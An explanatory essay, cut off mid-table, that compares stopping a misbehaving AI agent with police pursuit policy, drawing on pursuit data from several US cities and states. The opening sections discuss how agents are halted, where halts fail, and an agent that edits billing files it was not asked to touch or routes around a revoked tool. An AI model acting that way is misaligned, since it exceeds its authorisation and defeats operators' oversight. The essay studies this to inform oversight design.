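# When stopping a misbehaving AI system does more harm than waiting

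## What it means to stop an AI system, and why police pursuits are compared with it

An AI agent is a system that works on a task over many steps and acts through tools such as files, accounts and networks. Its overseer is the person, team or automated monitor that can stop or correct it. An agent misbehaves when it does something its operators do not allow, whatever the cause. The overseer can then halt it at once, undo its work, or keep watching and correct it later, and each of these can do harm. Police have faced a similar choice for decades when deciding whether to chase a driver who will not pull over.

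Suppose a company has set an agent to move 80,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. Halfway through, an employee watching the activity log sees the agent changing billing files that nobody asked it to touch. The employee can press a stop button, but that would leave half the records in the new database and half in the old, and the record being moved at that moment might be in neither. Otherwise the agent will keep changing billing files, perhaps forty a minute. It's also possible that the agent is doing nothing wrong, because the move may require those changes and whoever wrote the instructions may have forgotten to mention them.

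Pressing the button could trigger either an abrupt stop or a controlled one. An abrupt stop immediately halts the agent or cuts its power or access, leaving no time to finish or clean up. A controlled stop shuts things down in a set order so that the agent and whatever depends on it reach a safe state first. In the example, a controlled stop would let the agent finish its current record and the company set its website to read from both databases before the agent halted. Engineers made this distinction long before AI agents existed. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law governs the halting of machines and AI systems, cites a machinery standard that distinguishes immediate removal of power from a controlled stop after which power is cut. Some designs also include a pause, which allows the agent to resume later. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production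 AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause as a suspension that saves the agent's state and lasts until a stated condition is met or a time limit runs out.

No kind of stop repairs the billing files. Yan (2026, *Losing and Reclaiming Control*) reconstructed 30 public incidents with coding agents and found that stopping an agent often prevented its next step but did not leave a state the person could trust. Repairing the files requires a rollback, which returns the system or the data it changed to an earlier saved state, such as last night's copy. A rollback cannot reverse a payment that has already left the company's account. The company then needs a compensating action, a new action (such as a refund) that offsets one nobody can undo.

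The remaining option is waiting, which means letting the agent run under observation and planning to correct it later. An employee who ignores the problem and closes the log is not waiting in this sense. The cost of delay is the extra harm done before the overseer's next chance to stop the system. If the employee will next look in five minutes, and the agent will alter 200 more files by then, the cost of delay is whatever harm those changes would do. A needless stop is a stop made on a false alarm, and it leaves the company with a half-finished move and no benefit.

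### The parts of an agentic system

An agent has several parts, and the button has to act on at least one of them. A language model on its own only writes text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the program that engineers build around the model, often called a harness. The program sends the model a request. When the model's answer calls for an action, the program performs it and reports the result to the model, which then writes its next answer. This repeats until the task is finished. The program acts through tools, such as a command that edits a file or a connection to a database. To use them it needs credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that open an account or service. So when the agent in the example changes a billing file, the model writes an answer that calls for the change, and the program, which holds the company's database password, makes it.

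This division helps the overseer because, as Perez points out, the program is conventional software. Conventional measures, such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, work on it whatever the model writes. But the division also means there is no single place to halt the system. Perez lists six places and finds that a halt at any one of them can leave activity running at another. The following four are closest to the agent's work.

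| Where the halt falls | What ends | What can carry on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | New instructions | Instructions the program has already received | The model's provider |
| The program's access to a tool or service | Use of that tool | The program, which may retry, pick another tool or take another route | The company using the agent |
| The server running the program | The program's work on that server | The program again, if it starts up elsewhere | That company or its cloud operator |
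| The servers running the model | Answers to the program's requests | The program, with tool calls already sent | The model's provider |

The processors and the electricity supply lie beneath these. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators would need, and it does not recall messages already sent or restore records already changed in other systems.

A command can keep running after someone presses stop, and the reason can be quite mundane. In a test of his own harness, Joshi interrupted a command that took 30 seconds to run. The harness immediately recorded it as aborted before completion, but the command ran to the end in all three tries. Joshi tested only one program in one mode of use, so the result doesn't show how common the fault is. It does show that a harness can report a command as stopped while it is still running. The employee in the example could press the button,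 read that the job had ended, and turn away while a last bulk edit went through the billing files.

The last column of the table also matters, because the employee can probably revoke the agent's database password within seconds but cannot switch off the model provider's servers, and may not have the authority to take down a cloud server that other departments share. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to bring it to a halt "in a safe state". The Act does not define the phrase, and Perez observes that what counts as a safe state for an agent depends on which part someone halted and what they preserved.

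### What a police pursuit is

The Police Executive Research Forum's *Vehicular Pursuits* (2023), a guide for American police chiefs produced with US Justice Department support, defines a pursuit by two conditions. An officer must be actively trying to stop a vehicle, and the driver must refuse and take steps to avoid capture, such as speeding up or turning off the headlights. Ignoring the siren while obeying traffic laws does not by itself make it a pursuit. The officer may follow briefly to note the number plate and then deal with the matter another day.

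Police pursuits are dangerous out of proportion to the minor offences that usually start them. The Police Executive Research Forum reports that traffic violations set off more than 90 per cent of them. Crashes occur in at least 30 per cent of pursuits, and injuries or deaths in 5 to 17 per cent. Crashes involving pursuits killed 545 people in 2020 and 525 in 2021, according to the Forum's letter to its members, *Police pursuit policies should be more restrictive to save lives* (2023). In national data for 2009 to 2013, about a fifth of the seriously injured had no part in the chase.

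In *Police Pursuit*, the criminologist Geoffrey Alpert (1997) states the dilemma as whether the benefit of a possible arrest outweighs the risk to officers, the public and the suspect. Police forces differ in who makes that judgment. A discretionary pursuit policy leaves it to the individual officer, who sees the most. A restrictive pursuit policy allows chases only for listed serious offences or dangers, so the force does much of the weighing in advance. Some forces put a supervisor in charge of the decision, and a few ban chases outright. The Forum recommends a restrictive policy that allows a chase only if the suspect has committed a violent crime and poses an imminent threat of committing another. Similarly, the NYPD (2025) announced that it would restrict pursuits to "only the most serious crimes".

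### How the comparison runs

The chase corresponds to aggressive intervention against an AI system, especially an abrupt stop. Calling off the chase corresponds to waiting, and a later arrest corresponds to correcting the problem later, through rollback, compensating action or narrower limits on what the agent may do. The other road users correspond to the customers and connected systems that depend on the agent's work. A restrictive pursuit policy corresponds to a rule that reserves abrupt stops for grave cases, and a discretionary policy corresponds to letting whoever is monitoring the agent decide.

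A police chase differs greatly from stopping an AI system because a chase adds speed and danger to the road, while a stop normally takes activity away. In a chase, the police car travels fast too, and the fleeing driver may not have been speeding until the siren came on. If the employee's button works, the changes to the billing files stop. Police casualty figures therefore can't be used to measure the harm of stopping an AI system, and anyone who argues for waiting has to explain where that harm would come from. A closer police parallel to an abrupt stop may be a remote control that shuts down a fleeing car's electrical system, which Alpert described in 1997 as an emerging technology. It adds no speed, and how much harm it does depends on where the car is when the engine stops and who is driving behind it.

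Another difference is that the agent in the example is still committing its offence, at forty files a minute. A driver who fled over a broken tail light has, for the most part, already committed the offence, and much of the danger on the road comes from the flight. The closest police case is a driver who was already dangerous before police appeared. For such drivers, the Police Executive Research Forum allows rare exceptions to its strict rule. It tells officers to ask whether a pursuit makes the situation better or worse, and to break off if the driving becomes more reckless once they intervene. The same question applies to AI systems with little change, although the answer may differ.

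### Four conditions for carrying the lesson over

The lesson that many police forces have drawn is that officers should often let a suspect go for now. For it to hold for AI systems too, four things would have to be true:

1. Intervening itself creates danger.
2. The danger falls when the overseer holds back.
3. The overseer can find and correct the offender later.
4. Behaviour adapts to the known policy.

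Pursuit studies, AI incidents and experiments on AI systems can test each of these factual claims. One claim can be false even if the others are true. For example, an overseer might find that abrupt stops do real damage but that leaving the agent alone does more.

Crash figures leave little doubt that intervening by police chase is dangerous, but the danger of stopping an AI system depends on what the agent is connected to. Perez contrasts an escalator, which is usually safe to stop, with a chemical plant, where a sudden halt can release heat and pressure that the running process kept under control. An agent drafting a memo is more like the escalator, while one halfway through working on a customer database is somewhat like the plant.

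The claim that danger falls when police hold back rests partly on what drivers say about themselves. Alpert reports that, of 146 jailed suspects interviewed after fleeing by car, more than 70 per cent said they would have slowed down once they felt safe, which in a town meant getting about two blocks clear of the police. Officers surveyed in work summarised by Alpert (2010) gave a similar estimate, expecting a driver in a city to slow in just under two blocks. People who have been caught are not ideal witnesses to what they would have done, but the mechanism is plausible, since the driver is speeding because of the police. It is much less clear whether AI systems have anything like it. The employee's restraint would not lead the agent to leave the billing files alone. Holding back is more likely to reduce danger where the harm is itself a response to interference, as when someone cuts an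 agent's access to one tool and it reaches the same end through another.

Letting a suspect go is tolerable because police can often make the arrest later. The Police Executive Research Forum advises officers not to chase if they know who the suspect is, can make the arrest later, and would not significantly raise the risk to the community by waiting. An overseer usually knows which AI agent is misbehaving, while a patrol officer may not know who the suspect is, but it is less certain that the other two conditions hold for AI. Correcting an agent later requires an honest record of what it did, a saved state to return to, and someone who notices the problem. In 16 of the 30 incidents that Yan reconstructed, the person noticed only after the damage was done. Yan chose well-documented cases, so this proportion can't be generalized to all agents.

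The condition about adaptation is the hardest to assess, because adaptation can help or hurt. Drivers who know that police will not chase them over a traffic offence have less reason to drive desperately but more reason to flee. A guide from the Police Executive Research Forum cites research suggesting that ending chases would not significantly increase the number of suspects who flee. The same guide reports a 150 per cent rise over five years in drivers fleeing traffic stops by the Minnesota State Patrol, though it does not link the rise to a change of policy. New Jersey once again allowed chases of suspected car thieves after a spike in thefts. Studies of pursuit restrictions already include the effect of adaptation, whatever it is, because the drivers in them could learn the rule and respond to it. AI agents may respond differently or not at all. An agent that starts each task with no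 memory of the last cannot learn from experience that overseers tend to hold back, though it may encounter the rule in its training data or instructions. The people who deploy it can also learn what overseers will tolerate.

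## What happened when police forces restricted pursuits

In the early 1990s two American police forces changed their pursuit rules in opposite directions, and in both the number of chases changed sharply within a year. Metro-Dade, which policed the Miami area, limited chases to violent felonies in 1992 (a felony is a crime that can carry more than a year in prison), and chases fell by 82 per cent the following year. In 1993 Omaha, Nebraska, began to allow chases for offences that its old policy had ruled out, and chases rose by more than 600 per cent the following year.

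Both figures come from the study in which Alpert also interviewed jailed drivers. He reviewed more than 1,000 Metro-Dade chases from 1990 to 1994 and 229 Omaha chases from 1992 to 1994. Omaha's rise looks more dramatic as a percentage than as a number of chases. If the 229 records cover every chase, there were fewer than 30 in the year before the jump, because 30 chases that year and seven times as many the next would total 240. Both figures are simple before-and-after comparisons, with no similar force under an unchanged rule for comparison, so other events could explain part of either change, though probably not most of both.

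### New York's surge and reversal

Reducing chases is an improvement only if fewer people get hurt. The most useful recent evidence comes from New York, where police leaders increased chases and then reduced them again in little more than two years.

The increase began in late 2022 without any change to the written policy. The City (2023), a local news site, counted 304 chases in the first three months of 2023, against 214 in the whole of 2022, and two police sources told its reporters that the shift was deliberate but unofficial. In 2024 the force made 2,278 chases, according to ABC News' *NYPD changes policy on high-speed chases after injuries, damage and death*, and about two-thirds of them involved a driver fleeing a traffic stop. Streetsblog NYC (2024) reported 398 crashes after chases in the first eleven months of that year. In Astoria, a neighbourhood in Queens, 11 chases had ended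 in a crash in the nine years to 2022, and 26 did so in the next two. Then in February 2025 a new police commissioner limited chases to suspected felonies and violent misdemeanours, as Pattison-Gordon (2026) describes in *When Are Police Chases Worth It?*

John Hall and Justin Nix (2026) studied both changes in *Fast and Spurious*, a causal evaluation of New York's pursuit policy from 2022 to 2025. The crime analyst Jeff Asher summarises their results in *New Research Highlights the Cost of Police Pursuits*. Monthly chases rose from about 8 to more than 160, and chase-related collisions rose in proportion. The February 2025 restriction cut chases by about three-quarters, and collisions fell sharply.

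The timing is persuasive evidence that changes in police practice caused the rise and fall in collisions. If New Yorkers had begun to drive more recklessly in late 2022, that could explain the rise, but not why collisions dropped when a new police rule took effect. Any other explanation would have to fit both changes. If chases and collisions both grew about twentyfold, the risk in each chase stayed roughly constant, and the extra harm came from there being more chases.

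The New York figures show that fewer chases mean fewer chase crashes, but this is almost true by definition, because a collision can count as connected with a chase only if there was a chase. If a driver flees, nobody follows and the driver then hits a cyclist, that collision may never enter the count. The figures therefore overstate the number of crashes that the restriction prevented if some of the drivers whom police let go crashed anyway.

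Mayor Eric Adams defended the surge in chases as a way to deal with violent offenders, so Hall and Nix looked at shootings and robberies. They found no credible evidence that more chases had reduced either. Crime also did not rise after the force cut chases again. Pattison-Gordon adds that complaints about gunfire followed the same pattern. Hall and Nix conclude that a force should have evidence that chases prevent crime before it gives officers more authority to chase.

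This second finding is weaker than the one about collisions. Shootings and robberies have many causes, and most of the chases began with traffic stops, so any effect on violent crime would be indirect and hard to distinguish from normal variation. A chase policy is most likely to affect offences people commit with cars, such as car theft and fleeing itself. New York is also an unusual place to let suspects go, because the NYPD justified its restriction partly by saying that advanced policing tools make many chases of minor offenders unnecessary, and a rural sheriff may have few of those tools.

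### Fewer chases or safer ones

A restriction reduces the number of chases, but it doesn't necessarily make the remaining ones safer. Milwaukee loosened its policy in 2017 to allow chases for reckless driving and drug dealing. The table compares its first full year under the looser policy with the first month of New York's restriction, using counts from Pattison-Gordon and Streetsblog NYC (2025). The rates in the last column are calculated from those counts.

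| Place and change | Chases | Harm | Chases with that harm | Rate per 100 chases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York restricts (month from 1 February, 2024 and 2025) | 242 → 37 | Collision | 50 → 15 | 21 → 41 |
| Milwaukee loosens (2017 and 2018) | 369 → 940 | Injured suspect | 35 → 112 | 9 → 12 |
| Milwaukee loosens (2017 and 2018) | 369 → 940 | Injured bystander | 11 → 38 | 3 → 4 |
| Milwaukee loosens (2017 and 2018) | 369 → 940 | Injured officer | 4 → 13 | 1.1 → 1.4 |

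In New York the chance that a chase would end in a collision roughly doubled after the restriction. This estimate rests on only fifteen collisions, so the true increase could be a good deal smaller. But an increase would be expected if the rule removed the milder chases and left the ones in which suspects had most to lose. Alpert found that chases for felonies led to accidents more often than chases for lesser offences. Anyone judging the New York rule by its collision rate per chase would call it a failure, even though there were 35 fewer collisions in a month. An overseer who reserves abrupt stops of AI agents for grave cases could make the same mistake on finding that a larger share of the stops go badly.

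Milwaukee's rates also rose slightly when the city allowed more chases. Most of the chases in 2018 were over reckless driving, and more than half exceeded 75 miles an hour, so the looser rule added some chases of dangerous drivers. A rule changes which chases happen, so the average risk of a chase can rise under a stricter rule or a looser one. The total number of people hurt is the better measure, and in both cities it changed in the same direction as the number of chases.

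### Why national death figures cannot give the risk of a chase

The largest dataset covers the whole United States. In *Police Pursuit Fatalities in the US, 2009 to 2023*, Hendrix, Martin and colleagues (2026) used the federal database of crashes that kill someone within 30 days. They found 5,425 fatal crashes involving a police chase, which killed 6,352 people. The yearly number of crashes ranged from 280 in 2011 to 496 in 2022. After adjusting for population growth and the total number of crashes on American roads, they estimated that deaths rose by 2 per cent a year. Deaths were more common at night and in cities, and the adjusted rate in the South was more than four times that in the Northeast.

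This could mean either that chases are becoming more dangerous or that police are chasing more often. Someone deciding whether to start a particular chase needs to know the risk per chase, which is the number of fatal chases divided by the number of all chases. A database of fatal crashes contains only the first number. If a force made 1,000 chases a year, of which 5 ended in a fatal crash, and then restricted its policy and made 250, of which 4 did, the federal database would show a slight improvement, from 5 to 4, even though each remaining chase was about three times as likely to kill someone.

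The same limitation makes some percentages easy to misread. Hendrix and colleagues report that 77 per cent of the pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles who were in these crashes died. This is not a pedestrian's chance of dying when hit by a fleeing car, because the database leaves out crashes in which everyone survived.

Hendrix and colleagues cite surveys that put the national total at about 68,000 chases a year, and they count an average of 423 deaths a year, which gives roughly one death for every 160 chases. The surveys did not follow chases year by year alongside the deaths, so this ratio is a rough guide to scale and can't show a trend. The database also doesn't record each force's pursuit policy. Hendrix and colleagues recommend restrictions, and they call for researchers to link the crash records with pursuit logs and policies to find out whether restrictions reduce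 deaths. To support the idea that restrictions lead to fewer chases, they cite an earlier national survey, in which forces with discretionary policies made 17 chases per 100 officers and forces with restrictive ones made 8 or 9.

### Washington State's changing law

Washington State restricted pursuits for all its police forces in July 2021, then eased the restrictions in 2023 and 2024. Under the 2021 rule, officers could chase only if they had a reasonable suspicion of drunk driving, or probable cause (a higher standard) to believe that someone in the car had committed a violent or sexual offence or had escaped from custody. They also had to judge the person an imminent threat and get a supervisor's permission. In 2023 lawmakers lowered the standard to reasonable suspicion for all the listed offences and let officers notify a supervisor instead of asking permission. Since 2024 reasonable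 suspicion of any breach of the law has been enough, provided that the person threatens others' safety and letting them go seems riskier than the chase.

The legislature also paid for a study of the data. The University of Washington's *Vehicular Pursuits in Washington State* (2025) draws on records of 11,062 chases from 2019 to 2024. The State Patrol conducted 4,261 of them, and city and county forces conducted the rest. Chases peaked in 2020. State Patrol chases then fell by 70 per cent, to 376 in 2022, and rose again as the law loosened. Comparisons that start from the 2020 peak make the law's effect look larger than those that start from 2019.

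Other counts also show a fall in chases, but their figures differ. OPB (2022), a public broadcaster, reported State Patrol figures of 219 chases from January to May 2020 and 46 in the same months of 2022, a fall of 79 per cent. The university counted well over 1,200 Patrol chases in 2020, which is hard to reconcile with 219 in five months unless the two counts use different definitions. Sweeney (2023), in *The Effects of Restrictive Police Pursuit Policies in Washington State*, a master's project by a retired Seattle police lieutenant, found that chases by four forces fell from 572 to 16. The first period was more than twice as long as the second, but the monthly rate still fell by about nine-tenths.

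The university's data are a much better source on what happens during a chase. Traffic infractions were a reason for 31 per cent of the 6,801 chases by city and county forces, and major felonies were a reason for 7 per cent. Half of the chases with a recorded duration ended within three minutes. The suspect crashed to end 15 per cent of chases, a bystander was injured in 2.6 per cent, and 22 people died, 17 of them suspects. That is about one death for every 310 chases, half the crude national rate. The deaths and chases here at least come from the same records, although more than a tenth of those records do not show whether anyone died.

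The data have serious gaps for judging the law itself. In 58 per cent of those chases, the force's system did not record whether the officer had asked for permission or notified a supervisor, so we cannot tell whether that safeguard worked. Some chases that crossed boundaries appear twice. Most importantly, the researchers left out drivers who ignored an officer's lights and were not chased, because forces varied so much in whether they recorded them. A restriction is meant to turn chases into these events, so without them nobody can compare the harm from chasing with the harm from not chasing. An overseer of AI systems would have the same problem if they recorded every stop but none of the occasions when someone saw misbehaviour and let the agent run.

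People argued publicly about whether the law saved lives. Martina Morris, a retired University of Washington statistician working with police-reform advocates, counted 11 deaths linked to chases in the year and a half before the law and 3 since, a fall of 73 per cent, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Police pursuit bill has Washington Democrats at odds*. Matthew Hickman, a Seattle University criminologist whom a legislator had asked to review the work, wrote that a journal would reject it out of hand. KUOW's *Police pursuit debate in WA Legislature involves dueling data sets* reports that the consultant Bob Scales also challenged it, using figures from the state's Traffic Safety Commission that showed fewer deaths before the law and little change afterwards.

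The numbers are too small to support either conclusion. If 14 deaths fell at random into two equal periods, a split at least as uneven as 11 and 3 would happen about once in 17 tries. Such a split is even more likely because deaths in the same crash are not independent. The count leans towards Morris's conclusion if her data are right, but Scales argues that they are wrong.

### Whether more drivers flee

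The strongest objection to a restriction is that drivers will learn about it. One driver in Redmond, Washington, who had a suspended licence and was being followed by an officer, rang the emergency number, cited the 2021 law by its bill number and asked the operator to tell the officer to call off the pursuit. OPB found police chiefs across the state who believed that fleeing had become common. The State Patrol logged 934 drivers who failed to stop between 1 January and 17 May 2022. But it had not tracked such incidents before, so there was no earlier figure to compare this with, and the belief that it was a dramatic increase rested on the memory of veteran troopers.

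Two later claims do include a comparison. The Spokesman-Review's *Washington Legislature weighs changes to police pursuit after law enforcement criticism* reports that Spokane's police chief cited an increase of 48 per cent after the law, from 871 vehicles to 1,287. The state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs said that the number of drivers fleeing the State Patrol more than doubled from 2021 to 2022, according to the Gazette-Tribune's *‘So few’*. That second comparison needs a figure for 2021, which is hard to reconcile with what the Patrol had told OPB about its records. Changes in logging could also inflate the rise, because a flight that a pursuing trooper would have logged as a chase before the law might afterwards appear only as a failure to stop. The police groups were campaigning to change the law when they published these numbers, which is a reason to check them against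 the underlying records, though not to dismiss them.

Roger Goodman, a Democratic legislator who supported loosening the law, offered another explanation. He theorised that the fleeing might be related to a wider sense of lawlessness, which he connected with the pandemic and other factors, and he planned to explore this at a legislative hearing. The Redmond call and the accounts from so many separate forces still make it likely that the Washington law encouraged some drivers to flee, though it is not known how many.

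More fleeing does not necessarily mean more harm. If we take the 48 per cent increase at face value and assume that police chased every fleeing driver before the law and none afterwards, total crashes would still fall as long as an unchased driver was less than about two-thirds as likely to crash as a chased one (871 divided by 1,287 is 0.68). If police had chased only half of fleeing drivers before the law, an unchased driver would have to be less than about half as likely to crash. The argument therefore depends on how people drive when police do not chase them.

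The best direct evidence on that is still Alpert's interviews with jailed drivers. They wanted about two blocks between themselves and the police in a town, 2.3 miles on a highway and 2.5 miles on a freeway. At 90 miles an hour, a driver takes 100 seconds to cover 2.5 miles, which is a long time to endanger others on the road. The drivers' other answers were mixed. Although 71 per cent said they had been concerned for their own safety and 62 per cent for other people's, 53 per cent were willing to run at all costs and 64 per cent had believed they would not be caught. The interviews did not include drivers who escaped for good. Three decades later, the University of Washington researchers tried to interview drivers and others involved in chases, but too few agreed for any analysis.

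A driver can remain dangerous after police give up a chase or decide not to start one. Asher describes a shoplifter whom police followed only briefly. She kept driving erratically for several miles, then hit another car and killed two teenagers. In Olympia, dashboard video showed a BMW running a stop sign and a red light and narrowly missing other cars, although the trooper had decided not to chase it. We can't tell from these two cases how often this happens.

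It also matters whether every police agency stops chasing. In June 2025 a state trooper stopped chasing a Mini Cooper after about a minute at around 100 miles an hour, but a county deputy kept following it. The Herald's *Law enforcement in Snohomish County continues to seek balance for pursuits* (2025) reports that the car went through a barrier at a ferry ramp and landed upside down in Puget Sound, where two passengers died. In Atlanta, the city police had already limited chases to cases of suspected violence, but after a chase killed a 19-year-old bystander in 2025, city leaders had to ask the state police to adopt limits too.

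### Car theft and lost arrests

The evidence against restricting pursuits is strongest for car theft. Milwaukee loosened its policy in 2015 after a surge in thefts. In Snohomish County, north of Seattle, thefts rose by 75 per cent between 2021 and 2023, and The Herald reports that they fell by 32 per cent from 2023 to 2024, after Washington first loosened its pursuit law. Sheriff Susanna Johnson recalled one person who had stolen more than 100 cars in a year, and letting such a person go even a few times would clearly do harm. But a nationwide wave of Kia and Hyundai thefts overlapped with the Washington law, so thefts in the county could have risen and fallen without it.

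*The economics of crime deterrence*, a doctoral dissertation, tries to separate these causes in two studies. The first covers American cities that restricted chases to violent felonies. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in each of these cities with the change over the same period in cities that had not restricted chases. Fatal chase crashes fell, and car theft did not change overall, although this seems to have varied between cities.

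The second study examines the 2021 Washington law. To estimate what would have happened without the law, the dissertation uses the later record of a synthetic control, which is a weighted mixture of other states chosen to resemble Washington before the law. Car thefts rose sharply above that estimate and stayed there, even after the analysis accounted for the pandemic and the Kia and Hyundai thefts. Traffic deaths did not change, but this is weak evidence against the law, because chases cause only a few of a state's road deaths each year, and even a large proportional fall in those few could be too small to notice in the total.

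Theft responded in Washington but not, on average, in the cities. The dissertation suggests that the law's design may matter, since it took away far more of officers' discretion, and that differences in enforcement and in method may contribute. Publicity may also play a part, because a car thief is more likely to hear about a state law debated on the news than about a change to one department's manual. Restrictions also changed less for forces that were already cautious. Everett, the largest city in Snohomish County, told The Herald that the changes in the law had made little difference there because its policy had always been conservative.

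Restricting pursuits also means losing some arrests. In Omaha, 75 per cent of chases for reckless or drunk driving ended in an arrest, compared with 43 per cent of those that began because a vehicle looked suspicious. Alpert also found that adding police cars made both an arrest and a collision more likely, so a force cannot easily avoid the crashes without losing arrests. Judging by the Washington records, most of the lost arrests would be for lesser crimes, since 24 per cent of chases led to misdemeanour charges and 6 per cent to charges for major felonies. But 58 per cent of the records list no charge, in some cases because the driver got away, and nobody knows what those drivers had done.

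For a few families, the case against the restrictions rests on an arrest that police didn't make. Amber Goldade told Washington legislators that a man in a stolen truck had killed her 12-year-old daughter in January 2022, a week after he fled from police who, she said, could only watch. Morris replied that a chase might have caught the man, but that there was no good evidence that such cases were common. To find out, researchers would have had to track drivers whom police let go, and Washington's forces did not keep consistent records of them.

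Supporters of the law expected police to find many of these drivers later. Manka Dhingra, a state senator and former prosecutor, was confident that they would eventually face consequences. Police answered that they often could not see who was driving. The number plate on the BMW in Olympia belonged to a different vehicle. In the university's data, officers gave "suspect identified" as the reason for ending 25 of 6,801 chases.

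## How pursuit policies weigh the chase against the arrest

Police who call off a chase may still catch the suspect another day, so a pursuit policy has to compare an arrest now with the chance of an arrest later. The Police Executive Research Forum says the choice depends on whether the need to catch the suspect immediately clearly outweighs the risk of the chase. If officers know a burglar's name and address, a chase gains them an arrest tonight instead of tomorrow morning, and prevents only what the burglar might do overnight. But if they are chasing an unknown man who has robbed three shops at gunpoint in an hour, he could kill someone before they find him again.

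The danger of the chase can change from one minute to the next. Rain may start, or the suspect may leave an empty highway for a busy shopping district. Officers therefore have to repeat the comparison for as long as the chase lasts. Alpert suggests three questions for deciding whether to start or continue, which appear in PursuitSAFETY's *Pursuit Policies*, a page from a group that campaigns for stricter rules. Slightly reworded, they are:

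1. If the chase injured or killed someone, would a reasonable person understand why it took place?
2. Is catching the suspect immediately more important than the risk that the chase creates?
3. Is the chase more dangerous than letting the suspect escape?

An officer who compares the chase with an escape is weighing one danger against another. Asking how important the arrest is lets the officer also consider other reasons for it, such as justice for a victim. Asking what a reasonable person would understand makes the officer imagine the worst result before it happens. Few people would accept a cyclist's death in a chase over a broken tail light, even if the officer had been right to think a crash unlikely.

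### What each kind of policy leaves to the officer

Police forces differ in how much of this judgement they make beforehand and how much they leave to an officer who has only seconds.

| Policy | What the officer must judge in seconds |
|---|---|
| Discretionary | How serious the offence is, how dangerous the chase would be, and which matters more |
| Supervisor's approval | The same, until a supervisor takes over on the strength of what the officer reports by radio |
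| Restrictive | Whether the offence is on the list, how likely it is that someone in this car committed it, and whether this particular chase is worth the risk |
| Near-total ban | Whether the case is one of the rare exceptions |
| Total ban | Only whether the driver is fleeing |

The officer at the scene may see the most, but is also driving fast, talking on the radio and trying to judge their own skill, the traffic, the weather, the suspect's age and any passengers. In a lecture summarised under the title *Police Pursuit Policy and Practice*, Alpert said that some officers take it personally when a driver flees, and that most would rather have a clear, detailed policy than make split-second judgements by their own criteria.

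A restrictive policy makes only part of the decision for the officer. Under the usual rule, as described by the Policing Project (2025), a policing-reform group at New York University's law school that has drafted a model pursuit law, the officer must reasonably suspect someone in the car of a listed crime, usually a violent one, and must also decide that letting the person go would be more dangerous than the chase. The list rules out many chases immediately, such as one over a broken tail light. When the suspected crime is on the list, the officer still has to weigh the risks.

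A near-total ban can make the officer's judgement even harder in the few cases it allows. A bill introduced in the District of Columbia in 2021 would have allowed a chase only if the officer believed that the suspect had committed or attempted a violent crime, that the chase was necessary to prevent an imminent death or serious injury, and that it was unlikely to endanger anyone else. In a city, the last condition alone would rule out most chases.

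CJTEC's *Vehicle Stoppage and Pursuit Management for Law Enforcement Agencies*, a brief from a US criminal-justice testing consortium, reports that about 65 per cent of the agencies in a 2016 federal survey had restrictive policies and 25 per cent had discretionary ones. Discretionary policies were almost twice as common among state and highway police as among local forces. But policies called "restrictive" can differ widely. *Police Pursuits In An Age Of Innovation And Reform* (Lum and Fachner, 2008) applied the word to any policy that allowed chases only in specific situations or under careful supervision, including a model policy from the International Association of Chiefs of Police that could allow a chase whenever the officer expected to take the suspect into custody. Many forces that call their policy restrictive may therefore allow chases that the Police Executive Research Forum would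 not.

### The 2023 test and the power to end a chase

The Police Executive Research Forum's test for a pursuit requires that the suspect has committed a violent crime and poses an imminent threat of committing another. A car thief does not meet it, because the theft was not violent. Someone who punched a neighbour last month, and whom police can find at home, does not meet it either, because there is no imminent threat. A gunman in the middle of a string of robberies does, although the officer must still consider the road and the traffic.

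The threat has to come from the suspect's crimes, not from how they drive while fleeing. Without this condition, almost any flight could justify a chase, because most people who flee drive dangerously. Something similar already happens in states where fleeing is a felony. Roy Taylor, a North Carolina police chief quoted in the Police Executive Research Forum's *Debating pursuit policies at our Town Hall Meeting* (2023), described officers telling a court that they had chased a "fleeing felon" when the original offence was driving out of a car park at night without headlights. He said such a chase might run for 15 or 20 miles and end with the driver paralysed or a family of three dead.

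Forces also have to decide how sure an officer must be before starting a chase, and how recent the crime must be. Most accept reasonable suspicion, but Atlanta requires that the officer, or a colleague who has passed on the details, saw the offence. The Illinois State Police allow a chase over an armed carjacking only within 12 hours of the crime, because the car may have a different driver by the next day.

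The Police Executive Research Forum recommends that a chase continue only with a supervisor's approval. The supervisor should end it if the officer does not supply the necessary facts, and the officer should end it if no supervisor is available. Anyone involved, of any rank, may also call it off, so a chase continues only if several people agree. The Forum's guide gives a hypothetical example from Burlington, North Carolina, in which an officer radios that a car has not pulled over. The sergeant asks the reason for the stop and learns that the car's registration has expired and that the driver has now run a stop sign. The sergeant ends the chase and asks only for the car's description and direction.

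Ending a chase means turning off the lights and siren, slowing down, obeying traffic laws and reporting one's location. The guide is this specific because an officer might otherwise switch off the siren and keep following, which is more dangerous than chasing with it on. Supervisors should also listen for an officer who sounds too excited to drive safely. This oversight can fail if supervisors stay silent because they fear being held liable or looking weak, or if officers chase without telling anyone.

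### What the Roanoke study counted

Roanoke, Virginia, and the county around it have separate police forces. In *Measuring the Costs and Benefits Associated With Vehicle Pursuit Policies in Roanoke*, Gillooly, Owens and Mueller-Smith (2021) tried to put a money value on both forces' chases. The county let officers decide when to chase until December 2013, when it adopted a chart that limited chases and ruled them out for minor infractions. The city ended chases over non-hazardous traffic offences in March 2014. From February 2016 to January 2017, it also limited chases for misdemeanours and non-violent property felonies to low-risk conditions. The researchers compared each force's chases under its different policies, and local crime and arrests with figures from other Virginia forces.

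The expected cost of each chase was estimated by multiplying four numbers: crashes per mile, miles driven, the chance that a crash at the chase's speed kills someone, and the money value of a life. This was done separately for people in the fleeing car, pedestrians and police officers, with $200,000 in survivors' benefits added to the value of an officer's life. The equations count only deaths, leaving out non-fatal injuries, damaged property, officers' time and lost arrests.

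Under the county's old policy, the average chase carried an expected cost of $55.50 for people in the car, $61.50 for pedestrians and $85.63 for officers, or $202.63 altogether. The 109 chases in that period cost $22,087. The study gives the yearly cost as $1,841, which is this total divided by 12. But the period lasted seven years, so the yearly cost was about $3,200. Dividing by 12 also reproduces the study's other four yearly figures, none of which covers a 12-year period. The last column of the table corrects them.

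| Force and policy | Average chase (minutes) | Chases a year | Cost per chase | Published yearly cost | Corrected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| County, discretionary (7 years) | 5.2 | 16 | $203 | $1,841 | $3,200 |
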